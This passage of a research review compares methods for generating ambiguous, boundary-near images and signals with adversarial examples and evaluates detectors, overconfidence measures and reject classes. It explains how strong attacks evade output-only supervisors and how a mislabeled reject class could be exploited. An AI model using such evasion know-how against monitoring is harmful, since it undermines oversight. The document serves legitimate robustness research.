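The discriminator also supplies the label. It gives one value for each class at a given code, and AmbiGuess rescales the two values to sum to 1. If the values are 0.3 for "0" and 0.2 for "7", the label is 60% "0" and 40% "7". For the test set, AmbiGuess keeps an image only if the two probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the more likely class has a probability of at most 62.5%.

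AmbiGuess gets varied images by dividing the gap between two class clusters into a grid, discarding cells where the label at the centre is too one-sided, and sampling more often from cells where a small change in the code changes the image a lot. Weiss and colleagues trained 20 autoencoders for each pair of classes and discarded those with poorly separated or misplaced clusters. They released 20,000 training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

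AmbiGuess doesn't use the classifier under test, so it can't produce an image that is ambiguous only to one particular classifier, but its labels can still be wrong. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 random images from each data set and considered few of the digits bad. One exception was meant to be ambiguous between 0 and 1, but most people would see a plain 0 with a barely visible line inside it. They suggest that the line fooled the discriminator. But the discriminator receives only the latent code, so it would give a code in the middle of the gap a balanced label even if the decoder turned that code into a perfect 0.

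Many of the ambiguous Fashion-MNIST images are overlays of two items. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that most pairs of clothing classes have no realistic ambiguous cases.

They also checked the images with four types of classifier. When the training data included AmbiGuess's own images, the two highest-scoring classes matched the intended pair for 95% of the ambiguous test digits. When it contained only ordinary digits, they matched for 32%. The 95% result mostly shows that a network can learn to recognise which two digits AmbiGuess mixed, and it would be high even if people saw only one of them. The 32% result shows that an image meant to be ambiguous often isn't on an ordinary classifier's boundary between the intended classes.

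Still, the ordinary classifiers were much less certain about these images than about real digits, with an average entropy of 0.73 compared with 0.10. Weiss and colleagues did not ask other people to label the images, and they left a large human experiment to future work.

### What monitors can detect

In software testing, a supervisor is a monitor that flags inputs for which a classifier's prediction may be unreliable. A self-driving car, for example, could hand control back to the driver when its supervisor flags an input. Weiss and colleagues tested 16 supervisors on several kinds of difficult input, including AmbiGuess's images and adversarial examples from four attacks.

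They measured each supervisor's performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen difficult input gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect supervisor scores 1. The table gives results for three supervisors, averaged over the four types of classifier.

| Supervisor | MNIST, ambiguous | MNIST, adversarial | Fashion-MNIST, ambiguous | Fashion-MNIST, adversarial |
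|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.86 |

Softmax entropy uses only the classifier's output. The autoencoder flags inputs it reconstructs badly. MDSA measures how far the classifier's internal activations are from those for training images of the predicted class.

Ambiguous images lower the classifier's confidence but produce familiar activations. Adversarial images produce unusual activations, and their effect on confidence depends on the attack's strength. Weiss and colleagues explain that an attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves confidence low, which makes the image easy to detect from the output. A stronger attack could push the output for the wrong class close to 1, and a supervisor that checks only the output would then miss the image. In the linear example,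 entropy would flag the 5 with an output of 0.5 but not the one with an output of 0.018.

Combining a supervisor that measures confidence with one that detects unusual activations could in principle separate ambiguous images from weak attacks near the boundary. A low-confidence image is more likely to be ambiguous if its activations are familiar, and more likely to be a weak attack if they are unusual. Weiss and colleagues recommend combining several supervisors but did not test this use.

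The experiment also made the separation easier than it would usually be. Weiss and colleagues wanted to separate ambiguity from novelty, so they deliberately trained the classifiers on thousands of AmbiGuess images similar to those in the test set. MDSA's score of 0.31 means that it usually rated ambiguous digits as more normal than real ones, perhaps because digits generated by an autoencoder vary less than handwritten ones. In a classifier trained only on ordinary digits, ambiguous images might well produce unusual activations too, and MDSA would then flag both kinds.

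### Vibration signals with a chosen fault probability

People can look at a picture of a digit, but most cannot read the short recordings of machine-bearing vibrations that Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) used in *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*. The researchers trained ten networks to distinguish healthy bearings from faulty ones and used the average output as the fault probability. They then altered real recordings until this output was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

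They first argue that such signals exist. Suppose one signal has an output below the target p\* and another has an output above it. If a continuous path γ leads from one to the other without leaving the space of allowed signals, and the classifier f is continuous, then f(γ(t)) changes continuously along the path. By the intermediate value theorem, it must equal p\* somewhere:

$$f(\gamma(0)) < p^* < f(\gamma(1)) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(\gamma(t^*)) = p^* \text{ for some } t^*$$

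Alavi and colleagues point out that the argument does not show that this signal is realistic or that a given search will find it. It doesn't show that the signal is ambiguous either. The output reaches 0.5 on a path from a plain 5 to a plain 3, which passes through mixtures of the two digits. It also reaches 0.5 on a path from a plain 5 to its own adversarial copy, which passes only through pictures of the same 5 with more and more speckle.

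They compared two ways to find the signals. The first is a counterfactual search, which changes one recording x step by step to minimise

$$\alpha\,H\big(p^*, f(\hat{x})\big) + \beta\,\overline{(\hat{x}-x)^2}$$

where H is the cross-entropy and the second term is the mean squared change. This has the same form as Carlini and Wagner's attack, with a chosen output in place of a wrong class. The other way is PR-GAN, which trains a generator to add a change to a real recording, as AdvGAN does. Its loss combines a discriminator's verdict, the same cross-entropy and the average absolute change.

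The search was much more accurate than PR-GAN. Across both data sets and all three targets, its average error was between 0.005 and 0.008, compared with 0.046 to 0.059 for PR-GAN. The table gives the results for a target of 0.5, with 500 signals per row. The error, the share within 0.05 and the average change exclude signals that missed the target by more than 0.25.

| Data set | Method | Missed by more than 0.25 | Average error | Within 0.05 | Average change |
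|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | search | 0 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.060 |
| CWRU | PR-GAN | 74 | 0.052 | 62% | 0.123 |
| Paderborn | search | 0 | 0.005 | 100% | 0.051 |
| Paderborn | PR-GAN | 15 | 0.058 | 51% | 0.117 |

On the CWRU data, PR-GAN came within 0.05 of the target for about 53% of all 500 signals. PR-GAN makes one attempt, while the search can take up to 300 steps and check its result after each one. The search took 9 to 26 seconds per signal, while PR-GAN took 44 to 84 minutes to train for each setting but almost no time afterwards. Alavi and colleagues note that the methods differ in too many ways for the results to show which difference matters.

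They also warn that signals with an output of 0.5 may be closer to adversarial perturbations than to real borderline conditions. The concern is greatest for the CWRU data, where only 108 of 13,580 real signals (0.8%) had an output between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 9.6% of the Paderborn signals. A search that reaches 0.5 every time on the CWRU data therefore enters a region where the classifier has seen very few examples, and the classifier's output there may have little to do with the bearing's condition. Alavi and colleagues did not check whether the outputs were calibrated, so an output of 0.5 can't be read as a 50% chance of a fault.

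Their three measures of realism can't distinguish an ambiguous signal from an adversarial one, because they all compare the altered signal with its source. Returning the source unchanged would give a perfect score, and a small adversarial perturbation would score nearly as well. Alavi and colleagues suggest a physical test for future work. A damaged bearing vibrates at characteristic frequencies, and an engineer could check whether a signal with an output of 0.5 shows them faintly. Faint traces would be evidence of early damage, while an output of 0.5 without them would suggest a weak adversarial attack.

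### Where people and classifiers draw the line

Comparing people with classifiers directly requires a series of images that changes gradually from one class to another. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Semantically Ambiguous Images*, made one with Stable Diffusion by mixing the text vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit":

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{duck}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{rabbit}}$$

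The 300 images cover five mixtures from α = 0.3 to α = 0.7 and six guidance scales, which set how closely the image follows the text, with ten images for each combination. The images were made without a classifier, so they contain no pattern aimed at a particular network.

Each of 19 people saw every image for half a second and had to choose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's answers and found the mixture at which both answers were equally likely. The bias is how far this mixture is from 0.5, and is negative when the person starts to see a rabbit before the mixture is half rabbit. The sensitivity is the slope of the curve at that point, which shows how abruptly the answers change.

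For each of eight ImageNet classifiers, they averaged the outputs of the classes relevant to each animal and converted the two averages to a probability of "rabbit". They then simulated answers by drawing "duck" or "rabbit" at random with that probability.

People's average bias was between 0.00 and −0.03, depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers were more biased towards rabbits. At a guidance scale of 7.5, people switched from duck to rabbit at a mixture of 0.48, while ResNet-50 switched at 0.42. All eight classifiers switched between 0.40 and 0.46. So for images with a mixture of about 0.47, people leaned slightly towards "duck" and every classifier towards "rabbit". An image on ResNet-50's boundary would, on average, look more like a duck than a rabbit to people.

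Hu and colleagues conclude that people are closer to CLIP, the network that produced the text vectors, than the classifiers are. The difference may come partly from the labels. ImageNet has three classes for rabbits and hares, but the experiment counted only two classes as ducks, "drake" and "red-breasted merganser". If a classifier labelled a white farmyard duck "goose", that would not count towards "duck", and the balance would shift towards "rabbit". The bias was smaller in a second experiment with elephants and rabbits, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from the classifiers or from the generated images.

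The classifiers also tended to change their answers more abruptly than people did. The size of this difference is uncertain, because most of the published slopes lie outside their own 95% confidence intervals.

As with Mimicry's digits, these averages could be the same for ten true hybrids as for five clear ducks and five clear rabbits. Hu and colleagues could tell these cases apart with the data they have, by checking for each image whether the 19 people disagreed. The forced choice also leaves no way to answer "neither" or "both".

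### What each field borrows

The GAN methods for generating samples near the decision boundary take most of their techniques from adversarial attacks. *GASTeN* cites perturbation attacks, GAN attacks and an early proposal for a contest in unrestricted adversarial examples, alongside work on explainable AI and on model cards, which are short reports on how a model performs and where it fails. Cunha and colleagues present their method as interpretability work. An attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a wrong answer, so the attacker has to know the correct one. GASTeN can work without the correct answer, which makes generation easier, but people then have to judge whether the images are ambiguous.

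Explanation methods also borrow from attacks. The popular tool LIME explains a single prediction by making random variations of the input, recording the classifier's prediction for each and fitting a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show which features mattered. But if the input is far from the decision boundary, almost all the variations get the same prediction, and the linear model captures little about where the prediction would change.

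*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial attacks to find the boundary instead. For each of 150 slightly noisy copies of the input, it runs an attack until the classifier changes its answer, and then a second attack from that point until the answer changes back. The resulting pairs lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, and ABLE fits its linear model to these 300 points. DeepDIG brackets the boundary the same way, but with two autoencoders.

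Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on tabular data, such as records of credit defaults and measurements of mushrooms, with three types of neural network. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to measure how well the linear model matched the network near the input. With PGD as the attack, ABLE averaged 0.906, compared with 0.502 for LIME and 0.612 for the best of LIME's three variants. The gap may be smaller if all the methods are scored on the same points, because each was scored on points drawn by its own sampling procedure, and ABLE's points lie within a small radius of the input.

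ABLE's explanations were also slightly more stable. Khadka and colleagues compared the five most important features before and after a small random change to the input. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.932 for ABLE with FGSM and 0.903 for the most stable LIME variant. ABLE took 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per explanation with FGSM, about the same as or slightly longer than LIME, and 1.4 to 3.8 seconds with PGD.

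ABLE has no discriminator and no term for realism, and its points don't have to be ambiguous. Two nearly identical loan applications can lie on opposite sides of the boundary even if a bank clerk would treat them the same. Such pairs still show which features affect the network's output and where that output changes. Weak attacks are useful here because the aim is to explain the classifier, not to find cases that are hard for people.

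### Are boundary samples just weak attacks?

There is a good case that ambiguous samples and adversarial examples overlap. The speckled 5 solves the optimisation problems for both. PR-GAN is AdvGAN with a different target output and another discriminator loss, and the counterfactual search differs from a classic attack mainly in where it stops. Increasing the margin in any of these losses turns the boundary-seeking sample into an adversarial example.

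The usual argument for distinguishing boundary-seeking samples from adversarial examples is that boundary-seeking samples are realistic and people hesitate over them too. A perturbed 5 also looks realistic, so realism alone does not separate the two groups. Training against a discriminator can even favour weak attacks, because hybrids are rare among real digits and can be easier to detect as generated than a clear 5 with a faint pattern. If the generator can find such a pattern, it meets both the discriminator's and the classifier's objectives. How often this happens in GASTeN is unknown, because convolutional generators do not easily produce arbitrary pixel patterns and nobody has asked independent observers to label the images.

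Adversarial examples and ambiguous samples differ in whether people doubt the label. By definition, an adversarial example has a clear correct label and a truly ambiguous image does not, so no image can be both. But none of the losses measures that doubt, and a generator can't learn it from the classifier's output. A batch of boundary-seeking samples may therefore contain real hybrids, weak attacks and shapes that resemble no digit, all with a classifier output of 0.5.

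Adversarial examples can also be ambiguous. NatADiff's images that show both objects, and any digits that Song and colleagues accepted on a three-to-two vote, may not have a single correct label.

An image's distance from a confident prediction doesn't show whether it is ambiguous or adversarial. In the linear example, a change of 0.051 per pixel can raise the output from 0.5 to 0.982 for any image that starts at 0.5, whether it shows a speckled 5 or a perfect hybrid.

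Testing the image on other classifiers is more informative. A pattern tuned to one network's weights usually has less effect on another. Suppose a second linear classifier also gives the plain 5 a score of 4, but its weights have unrelated signs. The speckle would typically change its score by 0.14, so its output would stay near 0.98. A real hybrid should lower the confidence of most good classifiers, as AmbiGuess's images did. The test is imperfect, because separately trained networks share some weaknesses, and attackers can train against several networks at once. Several classifiers may also agree on an image that people disagree about, so asking several people about each image is still the most direct check.

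## What ambiguous samples are used for

Researchers use images near the decision boundary to measure a classifier's overconfidence, to explain where it is uncertain, to train it to abstain, and to give it harder training data. Measuring overconfidence works only if people also find the images ambiguous. Explanations can also use digits that are clear to people but hard for the classifier.

### Measuring overconfidence

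If a handwritten digit could equally be an 8 or a 9, a classifier that outputs 0.99 for "9" is overconfident, but an ordinary test set contains too few such digits to show this. Teixeira and colleagues built AmbiGAN to generate more of them. Unlike GASTeN's images, AmbiGAN's are meant to be difficult for classifiers in general.

AmbiGAN keeps GASTeNv2's Gaussian loss but applies it to the average output of 50 classifiers. These differ in their number of layers, feature sizes and initial weights, and no two share any training images. The GAN trains for 100 epochs without the classifiers, then for 50 epochs with them, while their weights stay frozen. Teixeira and colleagues trained it on 8s and 9s, on dresses and T-shirts, and on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, which they shrank from 640 to 128 pixels a side. For each pair of classes, they generated three sets of 5,000 images. They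 call these "companion data sets" because a tester would use them alongside the ordinary test set.

The table gives the ACD, calculated from the average output of the 50 classifiers, and the FID before and after the second training stage.

| Classes | ACD | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 0.08 | 3.2 | 17.7 |
| Dress and T-shirt | 0.06 | 11.8 | 34.0 |
| Pneumonia and normal | 0.08 | 17.3 | 18.6 |

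The FID of the X-rays hardly changed. Many ordinary X-rays may already be close to ambiguous, or a change too faint to affect the FID may have been enough to bring the average output near 0.5. In the second case, the X-rays would be low-confidence samples that a radiologist might read easily.

To score a classifier on these images, Teixeira and colleagues define a measure called hubris:

$$\text{hubris} = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\hat y\,\|\,\text{Ref})}{\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,\text{Ref})}\right)$$

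Here ŷ is the distribution of the classifier's outputs, Ref is a distribution in which every output is exactly 0.5, and U is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. A classifier whose outputs follow U would score 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63.

The formula cannot be computed as printed. The KL divergence between a spread-out distribution and a single point is infinite, so the fraction would be infinity divided by infinity. The published scores do fit a simpler calculation, which compares the two class probabilities for each image with an even split:

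$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

One would average this over all images and divide by 0.193, the average for evenly spread random outputs. For a given classifier's ACD, this calculation allows a range of scores for distance from 0.5, and every published score falls within that range. If the calculation is the right one, a classifier scores 0.10 when its output is 0.6 for every image, 0.49 when it is 0.75, and 0.85 when it is 0.9. Complete certainty about every image would score 0.97, so the maximum would be 0.97 instead of 1.

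Teixeira and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained networks, ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT, for each two-class task and then tested them. The table gives their accuracy on ordinary test images and their hubris on generated images. The last row uses AmbiguousMNIST, a data set from another group.

| Images | ConvNeXt accuracy | ConvNeXt hubris | ViT accuracy | ViT hubris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 99.95% | 0.97 | 99.07% | 0.89 |
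| Dress and T-shirt | 98.30% | 0.96 | 93.97% | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia and normal | 95.38% | 0.97 | 90.63% | 0.92 |
| AmbiguousMNIST, 9 and 8 | as for 9 and 8 | 0.97 | as for 9 and 8 | 0.92 |

ConvNeXt scores at or near the maximum on every set. ViT is less extreme, but even its lowest score, on clothes, corresponds to an ACD of 0.33, which means a typical output of 0.83 or 0.17. Teixeira and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt is about 3 points more accurate on average but 10 points more overconfident, and that ViT may be more reliable where ambiguity matters, as in medicine.

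That conclusion needs more evidence. A classifier that gave every image an output of 0.5 would have a hubris of 0, because hubris is measured only on ambiguous images. ViT may be less confident about everything, and the paper doesn't report either network's confidence on ordinary images. A hospital using ViT would also have to accept an error rate of 9.4% on ordinary X-rays, about twice ConvNeXt's 4.6%.

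### Ambiguous to people, or only to the 50 classifiers?

Teixeira and colleagues wanted images on which all the classifiers are undecided, but the loss uses only their average. If 25 classifiers give an image an output of 0.02 and the other 25 give it 0.98, the average is 0.5 and the loss is as low as it can be. Yet every one of the classifiers is confident. Applying the squared error to each classifier separately would prevent this. With outputs p₁ to p₅₀ and average p̄,

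$$\frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}(p_k-0.5)^2 = (\bar p-0.5)^2 + \frac{1}{50}\sum_{k=1}^{50}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The first term on the right is AmbiGAN's loss, apart from a constant factor. The second is the variance of the outputs, which measures disagreement. In the example, the variance is 0.23, close to its maximum of 0.25. The paper does not report the variance for the companion data sets, although anyone with the 50 classifiers could calculate it.

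Some evidence suggests that disagreement plays a part. For the digits, Teixeira and colleagues prioritised a low FID, so they chose the weakest pull towards the boundary of the six settings they tested, 2.5(p̄ − 0.5)². The pull in the settings selected in GASTeNv2 was 40 times as strong, yet the best ACD in that paper was no lower than AmbiGAN's 0.08. The digits and networks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison. But classifiers trained on little data often disagree about odd-looking digits, which would bring their average close to 0.5 even if the loss had little effect.

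The 50 classifiers had little training data. MNIST contains 11,800 training images of 8s and 9s, so if the classifiers shared them equally, each learned from about 236. An image that confuses these classifiers could be easy for ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on a large collection of photographs. ConvNeXt's high confidence would then be justified, and its hubris would reflect the weakness of the other classifiers.

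Teixeira and colleagues also measured relative hubris, which replaces the fixed 0.5 with the average output of classifiers not used to train AmbiGAN. ConvNeXt scored 0.91 to 0.95 and ViT scored 0.77 to 0.86. The result therefore doesn't depend entirely on the original 50 classifiers, but the new reference value also comes from classifiers.

The scores on AmbiguousMNIST are better evidence of overconfidence. Its creators mixed the latent codes of two digits in a VAE and used a separate group of classifiers to label the resulting images. They also used the amount of disagreement among these classifiers to filter out junk images, which AmbiGAN does not do. ConvNeXt's 0.97 on this set can't come from a peculiarity of AmbiGAN or its classifiers.

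Even so, AmbiguousMNIST is an imperfect check. Its images mix digits from all ten classes, and Teixeira and colleagues kept those labelled 8 or 9. A mixture of an 8 and a 3 could carry the label 8, and a classifier that has to choose between 8 and 9 should be confident about it. The dataset also includes, by design, images ranging from fairly clear to very ambiguous, so 0.5 is not the right output for every image.

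A data set with a similar name, *Mnist-Ambiguous*, gives each image probabilities for two digits, such as 0.54 for 0 and 0.46 for 5. A tester could use these labels, which are also machine-generated, to select only images that mix 8 and 9 and compare the classifier's output with the listed probabilities.

Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that human labels could help validate the images, and that their classifiers may not represent all others. A small check could use 100 companion images for which ConvNeXt gives an output of about 0.98 for "9". That confidence would be justified if people read 97 of them as 9s, but far too high if they read 60 as 9s and 40 as 8s.

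A first check could be done without people, by counting how often ConvNeXt and ViT choose different digits on images where both are confident. In each such case, either at least one network is wrong or the image has no single correct label, which would also make their confidence unjustified. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because the two networks may share mistakes.

### Explaining where a classifier hesitates

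Thousands of low-confidence images are too many for a developer to inspect one by one. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) reduces them to at most 15 representative images, called prototypes.

The method first generates 15,000 images with GASTeN and keeps those with a confusion distance below 0.1. It then records each remaining image's activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, so that images count as similar if the classifier represents them similarly. UMAP compresses these activations to between 10 and 60 numbers and is designed to keep neighbouring images together. The method then fits a mixture of 3 to 15 Gaussian distributions, each of which forms a cluster. Each cluster's prototype is its medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others. The medoid is one of the generated images, whereas an average of the cluster could be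 a blur.

The last step is to explain each prototype with GradientSHAP. It compares the classifier's output for an image with its average output for some reference images, and gives each pixel a share of the difference. It calculates these shares by averaging gradients at points between the references and the image. For an image that could be a 7 or a 1, the map of shares shows which pixels count towards each digit.

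Gomes and colleagues tried this on three small classifiers for each of five pairs of classes. Filtering removed 86% of the images on average, leaving about 2,100, and raised the FID by an average of 250 points. The smaller sets alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise, so many of the remaining images probably did not look much like digits or clothes. Gomes and colleagues describe GASTeN as inefficient at producing images near the boundary.

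The clusters were only moderately distinct, with silhouette scores from 0.26 to 0.52 across the 15 classifiers. This score compares each image's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and is 1 for perfectly separate clusters and about 0 for overlapping ones. The search for the best number of clusters often ended at 3 or 15, the two ends of the permitted range. This may mean that the images vary gradually instead of forming natural groups, which would make the number of prototypes partly arbitrary.

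Gomes and colleagues analyse in detail the example with the best silhouette score, a classifier of 7s and 1s. Its prototypes were more varied than a baseline selection, which included two nearly identical images and one that resembled noise. All the prototypes lacked part of the upper section of a 7. On the GradientSHAP maps, the top corner and the middle line counted towards "7", pixels in the centre counted towards "1", and the missing section appeared as a source of uncertainty.

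Gomes and colleagues think this supports their hypothesis that the classifier has difficulty learning that part of the 7. A more direct test would be to erase the same part from real 7s and see whether the output falls towards 0.5, then draw it into the prototypes and see whether the output rises. This would also show whether the pattern occurs outside GASTeN's images. So far, the evidence is a few generated images that the researchers judged by eye.

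If the pattern holds up, a developer could include it in a model card, for example as a warning that the classifier is unreliable on 7s with a broken top stroke. The warning is useful even when everyone reads the prototypes as 7s, because it identifies a fault that more training data might fix. If people hesitate too, the developer should note in the card that the image itself may not contain enough information.

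### Learning to abstain

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer and pass the image to a person. The simplest method rejects any image whose highest output is below a threshold. Another uses a separate model to decide from the image alone, without the classifier's output. de Jong instead added a third class, "reject", to a two-class network and used low-confidence images from GASTeN as its training examples.

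This requires many suitable images, so de Jong built AutoGASTeN, which automatically searches for good training settings. He compared five search methods, giving each 20 hours for the ordinary GAN training and 80 hours for the stage that includes the classifier. For the first stage, with 8s and 0s, the best method lowered the FID from 17.7 to 8.7. In the second stage, the search had to balance FID against ACD, and it found few good compromises. One setting had an FID of 12.0 and an ACD of 0.43, while another had an FID of 29.7 and an ACD of 0.29. In images with an ACD of about 0.25, de Jong found that the generator had added noise to the digits.

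The search could also change the number of filters in the classifier, so some of the improvement in ACD over the original GASTeN may come from choosing a classifier that is easier to confuse.

De Jong clustered the generated images with the method of Gomes and colleagues and picked the low-confidence clusters by hand. For the 8s and 0s, this gave the reject class 5,822 training images and 1,028 test images, about as many as each digit had. The table gives the F1 score after three epochs of training. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

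| Class | Without reject class | With reject class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Reject, digits | – | 1.00 |
| T-shirt | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Dress | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Reject, clothes | – | 0.98 |

According to the abstract, the network scores the same as one without the reject option. This is nearly true for digits, but the score for clothes fell by three points.

In both training and testing, the reject-class images came from GASTeN and all the other images were real. The network could therefore have achieved its almost perfect scores for that class by recognising noise or other traces of the generator rather than ambiguity. A fairer test would use real handwriting that people find ambiguous, or hybrids from a different generator.

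It is also unclear whether rejection reduces errors, because De Jong did not compare the error rate on accepted images with that of an ordinary classifier that uses a confidence threshold to reject the same number of images. On 8s and 0s there is almost no room for improvement, since the ordinary network is already more than 99% accurate. He points out that deciding which clusters are low-confidence is subjective, since one person may see a clear 8 where another sees a 0.

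De Jong distinguishes rejecting an image because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike the training data. A reject class made of noisy digits may mainly teach a classifier to do the second. That can still be useful, but an autoencoder that flags badly reconstructed images could do much the same without images near the boundary.

### Training on hard samples

TrustGAN also teaches a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but its generator looks for images on which the classifier is wrongly confident. du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, rescales the highest of n class outputs, s, so that guessing gives a confidence of 0 and certainty gives 1:

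$$C = \frac{s - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

With ten classes, an output of 0.9 gives a confidence of 0.89. The generator is trained to raise this confidence for any one class. No discriminator checks whether its images look real, so they do not need to show a digit. The classifier learns to give each generated image equal outputs for all ten classes, while still learning the correct labels of real digits.

For each batch of data, TrustGAN updates the generator, then trains the classifier on generated images and then on real ones. Two further losses reward the generator for making different images from different random inputs and for producing different predictions from the classifier. By default, the classifier trains on images from an earlier version of the generator in a tenth of cases, so that old weaknesses do not return.

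Accuracy on MNIST stayed at 99%. The table compares ordinary training with TrustGAN on inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The radio classifier identifies signal types and is tested only on types it never learned.

| Classifier and unfamiliar input | Average confidence, ordinary | Average confidence, TrustGAN | At least 0.9 confident, ordinary | At least 0.9 confident, TrustGAN |
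|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shown clothes | 0.84 | 0.03 | 57% | 0.1% |
| Digits, shown CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 28% | 0.2% |
| Radio signals, shown new types | 0.93 | 0.01 | 81% | 0% |

The improvement is large, and TrustGAN never used any of these unfamiliar inputs in training. It also did not make the classifier much less confident on ordinary test digits, 98% of which the classifier labelled correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9 after either kind of training. But du Mas des Bourboux did not test ambiguous digits, and a classifier that has learned that a shoe is not a digit can still be certain that a hybrid of 5 and 3 is a 5.

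The three-player GAN keeps the discriminator and aims for realistic images that the classifier gets wrong. Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, start with a class-conditional GAN and then train its generator on

$$\log\big(1-D(x,y)\big) - \lambda\,L_C(x,y)$$

where x is the generated image, y is the class requested from the generator, and L_C is the classifier's loss for that class. Minimising this makes the image more realistic for its class and harder for the classifier. The classifier then trains on these images with label y, so each network keeps adapting to the other. Vandenhende and colleagues intended λ to grow gradually and to stay small enough that realism comes first. The formula they print for it is always negative, which would make the images easier, so it probably contains a misplaced term.

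This loss has the same form as an attack's loss, but it can produce ambiguous samples. In one demonstration, Vandenhende and colleagues used points from two overlapping clouds instead of images. The classifier's loss would be highest deep inside the wrong cloud, but the discriminator should detect that points there do not fit their label. The generator ended up producing points in the overlap, where both labels are plausible. Training on such points is reasonable as long as both labels appear about as often as in real data.

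The main experiment used simulated images of 14 kinds of traffic sign in clear weather, snow, rain and darkness, with 100 training images per class for each condition. A classifier trained on these images alone reached 83.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 83.2% with added images from the ordinary conditional GAN and 85.4% with added hard images from the three-player game. When the classifier trained only on generated images, the hard ones raised its accuracy from 77.1% to 79.8%.

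The comparison with the ordinary GAN suggests that the images' difficulty, more than their number, produced the gain. But Vandenhende and colleagues give one figure per method, without a spread over repeated runs, so a difference of two points may be partly chance. They call the classifier more robust, although they measured only its accuracy on ordinary test images and did not test it against attacks.

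### Labels for training and questions for testing

Adversarial examples are mainly used for worst-case tests and adversarial training. A worst-case test measures the classifier's accuracy under the strongest available attack, using images whose correct labels are known. A stronger attack can only lower that accuracy, as happened repeatedly with the network from the MNIST challenge. In adversarial training, the altered image keeps its original label, so the classifier should learn to label the speckled 5 as "5" with high confidence.

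Accuracy has no clear meaning for a truly ambiguous image. A tester can instead check whether the classifier becomes less confident when people disagree about the image, or whether it rejects the image. The right training label also depends on what people see in the image.

| What people see | Suitable training label | Question the image can answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clear 5 that an attacker has altered | "5" | Can an attacker cause an error on a clear image? |
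| A clear 5 that the classifier scores near 0.5 | "5" | Which clear digits does the classifier handle poorly? |
| Either a 5 or a 3 | the shares of people who see each digit, or "reject" | Does confidence fall when the label is in doubt? |
| No digit | equal outputs for all classes, or "reject" | Does the classifier notice inputs outside its task? |

Adversarial training may teach a classifier to ignore adversarial noise without making it any less certain about ambiguous samples, and a classifier that is suitably unsure about ambiguous samples may still be easy to fool with adversarial noise.

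Training on wrongly labeled samples can create a new weakness. If de Jong's reject class contained many clear digits with a faint pattern, the network would learn to abstain when the pattern was present. An attacker could then add the pattern to any clear digit and force a person to read the digit. The network would make no wrong prediction, so a test that counted only errors would miss the attack. In the three-player GAN, a generated sign could change class but keep its old label. If a 30 km/h sign came to look like an 80 km/h sign, the classifier would learn to classify some 80s as 30s.
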